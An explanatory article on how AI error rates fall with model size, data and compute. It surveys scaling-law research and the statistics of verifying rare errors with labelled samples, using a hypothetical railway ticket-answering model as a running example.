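# How AI error rates change with model size, and what that means for verifying capable systems

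## Error rates, labelled samples and power laws

Larger machine-learning systems have generally made fewer mistakes than smaller ones when answering questions, classifying images or transcribing speech. The decline is often regular enough for researchers to describe it with a scaling law, a simple curve that relates a measure of error to the size of the model, the amount of training data or the computation used in training. As mistakes become rarer, testers have to check more answers to find one.

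### Errors, labels and size

The error rate ε of a language model that answers railway passengers' questions about tickets is the probability that its answer to a randomly drawn question is wrong. If ε is 0.16, about 16 answers in 100 are wrong. The error rate depends on both the model and the questions. The same model might err on 2% of questions about opening hours and 30% of questions about missed connections, so ε can change when passengers ask different questions. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) gives the general definition as the expected loss over the true distribution of inputs and correct outputs, where "loss" means any penalty for a wrong prediction. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is ε.

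Nobody has the full distribution, so testers can only estimate that expectation from labelled samples. These are test inputs for which someone has established, independently of the system, either the correct answer or a verdict on the system's output. For example, a clerk can label a fare question by looking up the right fare or by marking the model's answer right or wrong. The questions should not appear in the model's training data, because the model could then answer them correctly from memory.

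A model's size can mean its parameter count, N, which is the number of adjustable values in the network, or its training compute, C, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A common rule of thumb is that training a typical language model takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. N and C tend to rise together, though a developer can also raise C without changing N by training on more text.

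A language model is trained to predict the next token of a text, not to minimise its error rate directly. The training loss measures how badly it predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. Passengers, however, care whether the answer about their ticket is right. A test of this kind of usable ability, such as a set of ticket questions or a school exam, is called a downstream task. Loss and downstream error often fall together, but not always. If a model always gives its most likely answer, raising the probability of the right answer from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the loss but does not change the error rate.

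### Power laws and the error floor

A power law is a relation of the form ε = c·N^(−α), where c is a constant and the scaling exponent α determines how fast error falls as the model grows. C can take the place of N. Multiplying N by a given factor always multiplies ε by the same amount, whatever the model's starting size. For example, a model with ten times as many parameters has 10^(−α) times the error rate.

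The table below starts with a hypothetical model that has a billion parameters and an error rate of 16%, then increases its size tenfold at each step.

| Parameters | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.5, with a floor of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 16.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 10 billion | 12.7% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| 100 billion | 10.1% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 billion | 8.0% | 0.51% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 billion | 6.4% | 0.16% | 1.2% |

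The increase in model size needed to halve the error rate depends heavily on the exponent α. With α = 0.5, a model needs four times as many parameters. With α = 0.1, it needs 2¹⁰ times as many, or about a thousand. Measured exponents for language-model loss are small. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that with their exponents, each doubling of model size lowers the loss by only a few percent.

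On ordinary axes, the α = 0.5 column forms a curve that falls steeply and then flattens. The first tenfold step removes 11 percentage points of error, and the last removes about a third of a point. On logarithmic axes, which give equal distances to equal ratios, both steps look the same. Taking logarithms of the power law gives log ε = log c − α·log N, a straight line with slope −α. Researchers therefore plot scaling results on two logarithmic axes, where they can check for a straight line and read the exponent off its slope. A straight line is only weak evidence of a power law, because many other curves look nearly straight over a short range.

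The last column of the table adds an error floor, the level below which error does not fall however large the model becomes. The formula becomes ε = c·N^(−α) + a constant, and the line on logarithmic axes flattens out. Part of the floor can come from ambiguous questions. If a passenger asks what a ticket to Newport costs and there are several Newports, no model can be right every time.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and measured how error changed as they increased the training data and enlarged the models to match. They sketched the curve in three regions, an idea that carries over to model size. With too little data, the network does no better than guessing. Error then falls as a power law, and finally levels off at an irreducible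 floor. They list mislabelled examples among the likely causes of the floor, alongside ambiguity that no predictor could resolve. None of their real applications had reached the floor, and they confirmed it only on toy problems.

A curve can also flatten before it reaches a floor, because the model is too small. In the speech experiments of Hestness and colleagues, a network with 1.7 million parameters ran out of capacity and stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million went on improving until around 860 hours. Someone who sees only the small network's curve could easily mistake its limit for the limit of the task. Viering and Loog advise that for many problems the fitted formula should allow for error that never reaches zero, since a pure power law assumes there is no floor.

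### From a sample to a rate

Suppose the railway company draws m questions at random, has a clerk check the answers, and counts the mistakes. The share of wrong answers estimates ε, and a second draw would give a slightly different share. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in any test as a random draw from a much larger unseen pool, so the test score only estimates the score on the pool.

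The standard error measures how far such estimates typically stray from the truth. Score each wrong answer 1 and each right answer 0. One such score has variance ε(1−ε), the average of m independent scores has variance ε(1−ε)/m, and the standard error is the square root:

standard error = √(ε(1−ε)/m)

To calculate the standard error, the tester uses the observed error rate in place of the unknown ε. The true rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate about 95% of the time.

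If a tester observes a 16% error rate on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.16 × 0.84/1,000) = 0.0116, or 1.16 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 13.7% to 18.3%. If the observed rate is 1%, the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000) = 0.0031, or 0.31 points, and the range is about 0.4% to 1.6%. The second estimate is almost four times as precise in percentage points but much less precise relative to the error rate, because its standard error is 31% of the rate, compared with 7% for the first. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labelled samples, so halving it takes four times as many.

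The formula is an approximation, and it is least accurate when errors are rare. If the clerk finds no mistakes, the observed share and the standard error are both 0, as if the tester could be certain that the model never errs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, describe this problem and show that the formula is also unreliable in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower in smaller tests. They recommend other intervals, including the Wilson interval, an older formula that still gives a range of plausible error rates when no mistakes are observed. For ten mistakes in 1,000 answers, the Wilson interval runs from 0.54% to 1.83%, extending further above the observed 1% than below it.

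The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and many tests violate this assumption badly. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions about it, and when he accounted for this, the standard error was about three times what the simple formula gives. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the same effect on school mathematics problems made from templates, where the variants of a template share a story and differ in the details. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants each of ten templates. Once the tester knows whether the model can solve a template, nine more variants add little information. The railway company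 would therefore learn far less from a thousand rewordings of fifty questions than from a thousand separate questions.

### Three jobs under one word

Verification here means using labelled samples to estimate how often a system errs, to bound that rate, or to assess how far its stated confidence is off. These three tasks can place very different demands on the same set of labels.

One job is to estimate the error rate. The railway company wants to know how many complaints to expect next year, so it needs a figure with a margin on both sides. The calculation above provides such an estimate: 16%, with a range of 13.7% to 18.3%.

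Another goal is to show that the error rate is below a limit. Suppose the company will let the model issue refunds unsupervised only if fewer than 1% of its decisions are wrong. The difference between a true rate of 0.2% and 0.6% matters little to the company, but it wants to avoid approving a model whose true rate is 1% or more. If the clerk finds 8 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the estimate is 0.8%, which is under the limit, but a model with a true error rate of exactly 1% would make 8 or fewer mistakes about one time in three. Finding only 4 mistakes would be much better evidence, since a model at the limit would make 4 or fewer only about 3% of the time.

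The remaining job is checking calibration. Many systems can attach a confidence to each answer, and a calibrated system is right 90% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%. Calibration error is the average gap between a system's stated confidence and its accuracy at that confidence. To measure it, a tester usually groups answers by confidence, finds the gap in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size. Suppose the ticket model gives 500 answers at 95% confidence, of which 450 are right, and 500 at 80% confidence, of which 390 are right. The gaps are 5 points and 2 points, so the calibration error is 3.5 points.

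The overall error rate in that example is again 16%, but it does not determine the calibration error. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 84% and was right 84% of the time would have the same error rate and no calibration error. A sample large enough to estimate the error rate precisely may still be too small to estimate the gaps, because each gap has to be estimated from the answers in its own group. In the 80% group the standard error is 1.9 points, so the gap of 2 points could easily be due to chance. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) considers a model that gets 16% of the questions wrong on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. He estimates that the smallest calibration difference the exam can detect is more than four times the smallest difference in accuracy it can detect.

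The number of labels each of these jobs needs depends on how precise the result has to be. A fixed tolerance, δ, is the most the measured quantity can be off by, and it stays the same as models improve. For example, it could be one percentage point whether the error rate is 16% or 1%. A proportional tolerance is a set fraction of the error rate. If that fraction is half, the result can be off by 8 percentage points when the error rate is 16%, and by half a point when it is 1%.

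Wang argues that better models are harder to audit. The claim is about calibration under a proportional tolerance, but it is easy to read as a claim about checking AI systems in general. Judging either version first requires knowing whether the error rates of real systems fall as a power law in model size or compute, on downstream tasks as well as in training loss. If they do, the next question is how that fall changes the number of labelled samples a verifier needs for a given job and kind of tolerance. Both answers are needed before judging whether more capable systems are harder to check.

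## How error falls with model size and compute

Researchers found power laws in error rates before today's large language models existed. When Hestness and colleagues enlarged their networks to match growing training sets, error fell as a power law with a different exponent in each field. The exponent was 0.309 for the share of ImageNet photographs put in the wrong one of 1,000 categories, 0.299 for the share of wrong characters in transcribed speech, and 0.128 for the share of wrong tokens in German-to-English translation. Most earlier theory had predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1.

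The exponent depended on how mistakes were scored. Giving the network five guesses per photograph, and counting an error only if all five were wrong, raised the exponent to 0.488. A better network design lowered the error without raising the exponent. Two quite different architectures for predicting the next word had nearly identical curves, both with an exponent of about 0.066. One of them did about 1.5% worse with four layers than with two, but its exponent stayed the same.

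All of these exponents describe how error falls as data grows. Hestness and colleagues also recorded which network size did best at each amount of data, so we can estimate how error falls with model size, which they did not plot. On ImageNet, the best network's parameter count grew as the amount of data raised to the power 0.573. Halving the error rate would therefore take about 9.4 times as many photographs and 3.6 times as many parameters. If compute grows as the product of the two, it would take about 34 times the compute. The same improvement has an exponent of 0.54 in parameters, 0.31 in data and 0.20 in compute, so an exponent means little unless we know which quantity it refers to.

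### A joint law with a ceiling and a floor

If a network grows while its training data stay the same, it soon stops improving. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, a thesis that builds on work he first released in 2019, put both quantities into one formula. For a network with N parameters and D training examples, he starts from

u = a·D^(−α) + b·N^(−β) + c

The first term is the error due to limited data, the second is the error due to limited size, and c is a floor. This sum grows without limit as N or D approaches zero, but an error rate cannot, because a network that has learned nothing still guesses right now and then. Rosenfeld therefore passes u through a function that levels off at the error rate of random guessing, ε₀:

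ε = ε₀·u / √(u² + h²)

The constant h sets the scale of u at which ε levels off. When u is much larger than h, ε is close to ε₀, which is 0.9 for ten equally common categories. When u is much smaller than h, ε is close to (ε₀/h)u, so the two power laws reappear.

Rosenfeld tested the formula on six image datasets, where it described the error rate, and on three text datasets, where it described the loss. The ImageNet networks varied in size by a factor of about 4,000, up to 25.5 million parameters. With at most six adjustable constants, the formula fitted the 42 to 49 combinations of model and data size for each dataset with an average deviation below 1%. He also fitted it only to ImageNet networks with at most a sixteenth of the full parameter count and an eighth of the data, then predicted the errors of the larger ones. The predictions were off by 4.5% of the error rate on average. He presents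 the formula as a good approximation and does not claim it is the true underlying relation.

If the formula is roughly right, error falls as a power law in model size only while the size term dominates. Once the data term or the floor is larger, adding parameters reduces error only slightly. Most later work avoids this by increasing the data along with the model size.

### The loss of language models

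Kaplan and colleagues measured how loss, rather than error rate, changed with scale in language models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss fell as a power law, with an exponent of 0.076 in parameters, 0.095 in data and 0.050 in compute, in each case when nothing else was limiting the model.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a sum much like Rosenfeld's:

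L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fitted a formula for loss with exponents α = 0.34 for parameters and β = 0.28 for data, and a floor E of about 1.69. The floor exists because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next.

Most of the difference between Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 and Kaplan's 0.076 comes from the loss floor, E. Hoffmann's exponent applies only to the part of the loss above E. With Hoffmann's constants and unlimited data, going from 100 million to 10 billion parameters cuts that part from 0.77 to 0.16, but the total loss falls only from 2.46 to 1.85. A pure power law through those two totals would have an exponent of 0.06.

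### Why a law for loss is not a law for error

Training loss alone does not determine a model's accuracy on an exam. Few of the tokens that count towards the loss have much to do with any given exam. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, compared models that had reached the same training loss by different routes. At equal loss, smaller models could outscore larger ones on C-Eval, a Chinese-language exam. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models trained with a constant learning rate (the size of the adjustments that training makes to the parameters) did better than models with the same loss whose learning rate fell over time.

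Using the loss on the exam's correct answers instead of the loss on ordinary text solves only part of the problem, because the same average loss can go with different error rates. Suppose a model samples its answers, so that it gets a question right with probability p and has a loss of −ln p on it. If the loss is 1.1 on each of two questions, the model gets each one right 33% of the time, so its error rate is 67%. If the losses are 0.1 and 2.1, the average is still 1.1, but the model gets one question right 90% of the time and the other 12%, so its overall error rate is 49%.

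Xu and colleagues deal with this by grouping questions of similar difficulty, so that the losses within a group vary little. They assume that the loss on correct answers follows a power law with a floor. If g is the accuracy of random guessing, accuracy within a group is then approximately

g + (1 − g)·exp(−a·C^(−b) − c)

A more common approach has two stages. A developer first fits a curve from compute to loss, then a second curve from loss to accuracy. For the second stage Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, used an exponential map for the error averaged over many tasks:

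Err = ε₀ − k·e^(−γL)

Here ε₀ is the error of a model with very high loss, and k and γ are constants that they fitted. Substituting a loss curve of the form L = E + a·C^(−b) shows what the map implies for error. Writing K for k·e^(−γE),

Err = ε₀ − K·exp(−γa·C^(−b))

For large C the exponential is close to 1 − γa·C^(−b), and so

Err ≈ (ε₀ − K) + Kγa·C^(−b)

This is a power law plus a constant. Its exponent b is the same as the exponent for the loss above its floor, which is why error can fall much faster than total loss. The constant ε₀ − K is the error floor. The loss curve doesn't require this floor to be zero, so even a perfect power law in loss would not guarantee that errors keep getting rarer.

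### Fitting accuracy directly

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fits accuracy directly against compute, without using loss as an intermediate step. The Apple team ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17.6 billion parameters and about 350 billion tokens of training text. Three-quarters of the text was general web pages, and the rest was code and mathematics. The main fits use models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues found to make the best use of compute.

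They tested the models on twelve benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A plain power law for accuracy did not suit the results. Such a curve rises fastest at the start and flattens from there, whereas accuracy on several benchmarks rose slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. The logarithm of accuracy behaved better. With Q for accuracy, their law is

−log Q = A/C^α

where A and α differ between benchmarks. When C is small, the right-hand side is large and Q is near zero. As C grows, Q approaches 1.

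On a multiple-choice test Q never gets near zero, because guessing earns some marks. For those tests Krajewski and colleagues first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

The estimate of Q_random is the average score of ten tiny models trained for this purpose. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with mostly four options, the tiny models averaged 29%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With 29% as the baseline, a model with 79% raw accuracy has a rescaled accuracy of about 70%.

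To test the law, they fitted it to runs that used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ operations, then predicted the accuracy of larger models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The mean absolute error was 0.0203, or about two percentage points of accuracy, compared with 0.0254 for a "broken" power law, which has more constants and lets the slope change partway along the curve.

The simple law predicted better on average, but this is weak evidence for preferring it. Each form predicted better on six of the twelve benchmarks, and the simple law had the better average because its worst misses were smaller. In its favour, its predictions usually changed less when the team moved the cut-off between the runs they fitted and the runs they predicted.

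The direct fit had a clearer advantage over the two-stage method, which predicts loss first and then uses it to predict accuracy. Meta's developers had used the two-stage method for their Llama 3 models. In a separate comparison, Krajewski and colleagues found a mean absolute error of 0.015 for the direct fit, and of 0.044 and 0.047 for two versions of the two-stage method. They attribute the gap to small errors in the predicted loss becoming larger errors in the predicted accuracy.

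They also fitted a version with separate terms for parameters and data, −log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β, using models with different numbers of tokens per parameter. It predicted held-out accuracies with a mean absolute error of 0.0182. The results depended heavily on the training data. When the team trained on web text alone, the law still fitted eight benchmarks, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance.

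Krajewski's law, the formula of Xu and colleagues, and the formula that follows from Gadre's map have nearly the same shape. In all three, the logarithm of accuracy, corrected for guessing, is a power law in compute, with or without an added constant. This agreement is weaker support for that shape than three independent findings would be, because Xu's formula and the one from Gadre's map both rest on an assumed power law in loss. Krajewski and colleagues don't explain why their law should hold.

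### From log accuracy to error rate

Accuracy is 1 − ε, so the law for a test without guessing reads −log(1 − ε) = A/C^α. For small ε, the expansion

−log(1 − ε) = ε + ε²/2 + ε³/3 + …

is dominated by its first term, which gives

ε ≈ A/C^α

This is an ordinary power law for the error rate, with no floor. The approximation is good when errors are fairly uncommon. The exact error rate is 0.095 when A/C^α is 0.1, and 0.00995 when A/C^α is 0.01. The approximation fails at higher error rates. When A/C^α is 0.5, the exact error rate is 0.39, and it falls more slowly with compute than the exponent α suggests.

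Correcting for guessing multiplies A/C^α by 1 − Q_random, where Q_random is the accuracy expected from random guessing, and doesn't change the exponent α. On a test with four equally likely options, Q_random is 0.25, so ε ≈ 0.75·A/C^α.

The column headings in Krajewski and colleagues' appendix of fitted constants appear to be wrong. The values under α run from about 7 to 19, which would mean that doubling compute divides −log Q by more than a hundred. The numbers make sense if the column headed A holds e^(−α) and the column headed α holds the natural logarithm of A. A second set of fits, with separate terms for parameters and data, supports this reading. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows as the square of the parameter count, so the exponent for parameters should be about twice the exponent for compute. For ARC-Easy, the corrected compute exponent is 0.184, which predicts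 a parameter exponent of about 0.37. The second set of fits gives 0.375 for parameters and 0.381 for data.

The table below uses the corrected exponents. The last column gives the approximate error rate of the large held-out models, calculated by dividing the law's average absolute prediction error by its average relative prediction error.

| Benchmark | Kind of question | α (compute) | Compute needed to halve a small error rate | Error rate of held-out models |
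|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.373 | 6 times | 42% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation | 0.287 | 11 times | 20% |
| SciQ | Science exam | 0.266 | 14 times | 7% |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 0.226 | 22 times | 27% |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 0.207 | 29 times | 58% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 0.186 | 41 times | 48% |
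| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 0.184 | 43 times | 22% |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 0.182 | 45 times | 25% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 0.175 | 52 times | 67% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 0.154 | 90 times | 19% |
| LBPP | Harder programming | 0.138 | 151 times | 89% |
| WebQS | Questions typed into a search engine | 0.129 | 214 times | 77% |

Most of these error rates are still too high for the small-error approximation. Under the full formula, cutting the ARC-Easy error rate from 22% to 11% would take about 70 times the compute, compared with the 43 times implied by the exponent alone. The law also assumes that accuracy can reach 100%, and for some benchmarks a version with an error floor predicted the large models' results better.

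### A direct law in model size

In *Pixel is All You Need*, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) fitted a power law to an error rate against model size, without taking the logarithm of accuracy. Their models handle text only as images. Each model receives an image of a question and solves it by drawing its working onto the image, one line at a time. The team measured the error per step. For text, this is the share of new images that contain a wrong character when each step starts from a correct image.

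They trained models of five sizes, five times each, and fitted the law to the four smaller sizes, from 7.6 million to 130 million parameters. On arithmetic and factual questions, the exponent was 0.360, and the measured error of the largest model, with 458 million parameters, was within 2% of the prediction. On a curve-tracing task, the exponent was 0.340 and the prediction was 8% off. The error per step on the text tasks fell from 17.4% for the smallest model to 3.7% for the largest.

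These models are tiny and unusual, and the trend is based on only five sizes. But they show how error per step can follow a smooth law while accuracy on whole problems changes abruptly. If a problem takes ten steps and any mistake ruins it, an error rate of 17.4% per step gives about a 15% chance of success, and a rate of 3.7% gives about 69%. On word problems, accuracy rose from 3.7% at 7.6 million parameters to 78.6% at 130 million. Once mistakes are rare, the chance of failing a ten-step problem is roughly ten times the error per step, so it falls with the same exponent.

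### How much scale it takes to halve the error

If error falls as a power of scale with exponent α, halving the error means multiplying scale by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5, about 8 when α is 0.34 and about 23 when α is 0.22. Cutting the error to a tenth means multiplying scale by 10^(1/α), which is 100, about 870 and about 35,000 for the same exponents. The next table applies the halving formula to the main exponents measured so far.

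| Source | What falls | What grows | Exponent | Growth needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Error on ImageNet, one guess | Data | 0.309 | 9.4 times |
| Hestness and colleagues | Error in speech, per character | Data | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Hestness and colleagues | Error in translation, per token | Data | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Total loss | Parameters | 0.076 | 9,100 times |
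| Kaplan and colleagues | Total loss | Compute | 0.050 | 1 million times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss due to limited size | Parameters | 0.34 | 7.7 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss due to limited data | Data | 0.28 | 12 times |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Error on twelve benchmarks, when small | Compute | 0.13 to 0.37 | 6 to 214 times |
| Chu and colleagues | Error per step, text tasks | Parameters | 0.360 | 6.9 times |
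| Chu and colleagues | Error per step, tracing curves | Parameters | 0.340 | 7.7 times |

The slopes for total loss are very shallow, which is easy to miss on the published charts. In the best-known chart from Kaplan and colleagues, the line for compute runs from one corner to the other only because the two axes have very different scales. Across the chart, compute grows by a factor of about a million while loss roughly halves. With equal scales on both axes, the line would drop one unit for every twenty across, so the compute needed grows as the 20th power of the improvement in loss.

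Error rates fall faster than that. The median exponent across Krajewski's twelve benchmarks is 0.185, so halving a small error rate takes about 42 times as much compute. This is expensive, but developers have repeatedly paid for increases of that order. By outside estimates, training compute grew about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and about 70-fold again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At the median exponent, a 70-fold increase divides a small error rate by about 2.2.

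Real systems can improve faster than the exponents above suggest, because developers change more than the amount of compute. Those exponents all come from series of models that share one recipe. Hestness and colleagues found that a better architecture can lower the whole line, and the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant can also change its accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues tested only models that had not had this further training, and they warn that the exponents may depend on the recipe.

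### Tests on larger models

Xu and colleagues tested their formula on a language model with 70 billion parameters, four times the size of Krajewski's largest. Across eight benchmarks, their predictions missed the measured accuracy by 1.55% on average. The power law was only one part of their procedure. They first had smaller models answer every question 100 times, grouped the questions by how success rates rose with model size, and set aside the groups whose curves were too flat or erratic to extrapolate. They then fitted the formula to each remaining group and used another curve to convert the predicted accuracy on those questions into accuracy on the whole benchmark. The result supports the procedure as a whole, but it doesn't show that the error rate on a complete benchmark follows a single power law up to 70 billion parameters.

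OpenAI made a similar prediction for GPT-4, whose training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by outside estimates, some 500 times as many as Krajewski and colleagues' largest run. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the success rate on HumanEval, using models trained with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and extrapolated it to GPT-4. The fit covered only part of the benchmark, as Xu and colleagues point out, and on some problems larger models did worse than smaller ones even though the average improved smoothly.

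A large model does not necessarily have a low error rate on a given test. The lowest error rate among Krajewski's held-out results was about 7%, and Chu's largest model still got 3.7% of its steps wrong. Predicting when a system will err once in a thousand answers with either law means extrapolating well below any error rate at which they checked it.

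## Where the power law fails

On many tests, accuracy does not improve steadily as models get larger. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) looks separately at each of the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%).

Gadre's exponential map described the error averaged over many tasks. If it also held for a single task, plotting that task's error against e^(−γL), where L is the loss, would give a straight line. Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the 28 tasks that didn't show a clear line into five patterns. In inverse scaling, accuracy gets worse as loss falls. In nonmonotonic scaling, accuracy changes direction, for example rising and then falling. On noisy tasks, accuracy improves with a lot of scatter, and on trendless tasks it shows no relation to loss. In breakthrough scaling,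 accuracy stays flat and then climbs steeply along an S-shaped curve.

Only some of these patterns contradict the idea that errors become rarer as models grow. A breakthrough, for example, is still an improvement, though it is hard to predict. Some of the scatter may come from sampling error in the tests. On a test with 200 questions, a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so scores would vary unevenly with model size even if the true error rate fell smoothly.

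### Same models, different trends

The trend also depends on the validation text, which researchers hold back from training and use to measure the loss. Comparing models trained on different collections of text requires a common validation text. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve when the loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on samples of 100 programming languages, the C4 models looked much better, scoring higher even at a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same change of validation text reversed which group looked better.

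These plots use the same model answers and differ only in the horizontal axis. A likely explanation is that RedPajama contains program code and C4 contains very little, so RedPajama models predict code better than C4 models with similar skill in English.

Whether accuracy follows a clear trend can also depend on the details of the test and the range of models. Ten of the tasks also appear in a 2025 project by Magnusson and colleagues, who trained models with 20 million to a billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy was nonmonotonic in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. The two projects used different prompts and model designs, and Gadre's version of the test had fewer answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Gadre's results showed a trend but Magnusson's did not, because Magnusson's models covered too narrow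 a range of loss to reveal one.

Poor tuning could also hide trends. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained small models with many random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they could not see a reliable scaling law for loss. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings. The share of combinations that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. These results concern training loss, so they don't show that better tuning would make the irregular tasks regular.

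### Why the direct fits look more regular

Krajewski and colleagues fitted accuracy directly against compute on twelve benchmarks and predicted larger models' accuracy to within about two points on average. The two studies measured different things, so this result is less at odds with the figure of 39% than it seems. Lourie, Hu and Cho tested whether loss determines accuracy through one particular curve, for models trained on several collections of text. In their main experiments, Krajewski and colleagues tested whether compute predicts accuracy when every model shares one training recipe, which removes most of the variation described above.

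The choice of tests and runs also helped Krajewski's law fit. Krajewski used popular benchmarks on which models of this size make clear progress, while Gadre's 46 tasks include some from BIG-Bench, a collection meant partly to find things models could not yet do. Krajewski's team also excluded from the fits any run that scored within five points of guessing, where results are noisiest. Their law is S-shaped when accuracy is plotted against the logarithm of compute, so it might fit some breakthrough tasks that failed the straight-line test well.

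Krajewski and colleagues warn that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks, and that composite tests can show steps or reversals. Averages are easier to forecast. They predicted the mean score on ten benchmarks to within 1.2 points, compared with about 1.7 points when they predicted each one separately. But an average is of limited use to someone who needs to know how often a model will misquote a train fare. They need evidence of a trend on fare questions, from models built in the same way.

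### Forecasting from better measurements

If every small model scores near zero on a test, there is no trend to extrapolate. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make the test easier by a controlled amount. They show a model part of a worked solution, for instance with half the words hidden, and measure how accuracy rises as they reveal more. They then fit one S-shaped curve relating accuracy to both model scale and the amount of help, and use its value at zero help as the forecast.

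On GSM8K, they fitted the curve to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, all of which scored about 2% or less without help. Here the help came from a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced the choice of each token. The forecast for a model with a thousand times the compute was within 3 percentage points of its actual accuracy, 25.9%, while a standard fit missed by 13 points. Across all their model families and tests, hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

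The comparison favours hints somewhat, because the main results leave out families in which every model already scored above zero. The GSM8K forecasts also needed several training runs at most sizes. With one run per size, the average error over different sets of fitted models rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. More importantly for rare errors, the method works by making a test easier, which helps to forecast models that get nearly everything wrong but not models that get nearly everything right.

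Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also start from worked solutions, but they don't ask the model to answer anything. They feed it an expert's solution and measure its predictions at each token, such as whether the expert's next token was the one it predicted as most likely. They combined 80 such measures to rank 18 models on tests that they had not used to choose the combination. The rank correlation with the models' true accuracy was 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For loss on ordinary web text, the correlation was only 0.36. A correct ranking doesn't give the models' error rates, but in a separate experiment the measures roughly halved the error of accuracy forecasts over an 18-fold increase in compute.

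*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces formulas with a neural network that learns from the records of many published models how to continue an accuracy curve. Its predictions on 66 tasks were off by 1.99 points on average, compared with 3.56 for logistic (S-shaped) scaling laws. The network is useful for choosing between training runs, but it is hard to trust at error rates that few of its training curves reached.

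### A floor is a modelling choice

Even where the trend is smooth, a forecaster has to decide whether the formula should include an error floor, a level at which improvement eventually stops. Without one, the formula predicts that errors will keep getting rarer. Results from the tested models are often not enough to show which version is right.

Suppose the railway company tests three ticket models, each ten times the size of the last. Let s be a model's size relative to the smallest. Two formulas for the error rate are

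ε = 16% · s^(−0.5)

ε = 0.5% + 15.5% · s^(−0.575)

| Relative size, s | Tested? | Without a floor | With a floor of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 10 | Yes | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| 100 | Yes | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | No | 0.51% | 0.79% |
| 10,000 | No | 0.16% | 0.58% |
| 100,000 | No | 0.05% | 0.52% |

Among the tested models, the two curves differ most at s = 10, by less than half a percentage point. With 1,000 questions the standard error is about 0.7 points, so the company could not tell the curves apart. At s = 100,000 the predicted error rates differ tenfold, with about one wrong answer in 2,000 on the first curve and one in 190 on the second. If the company requires fewer than one error in 1,000, the first curve meets that requirement at about 26,000 times the smallest size, and the second never does.

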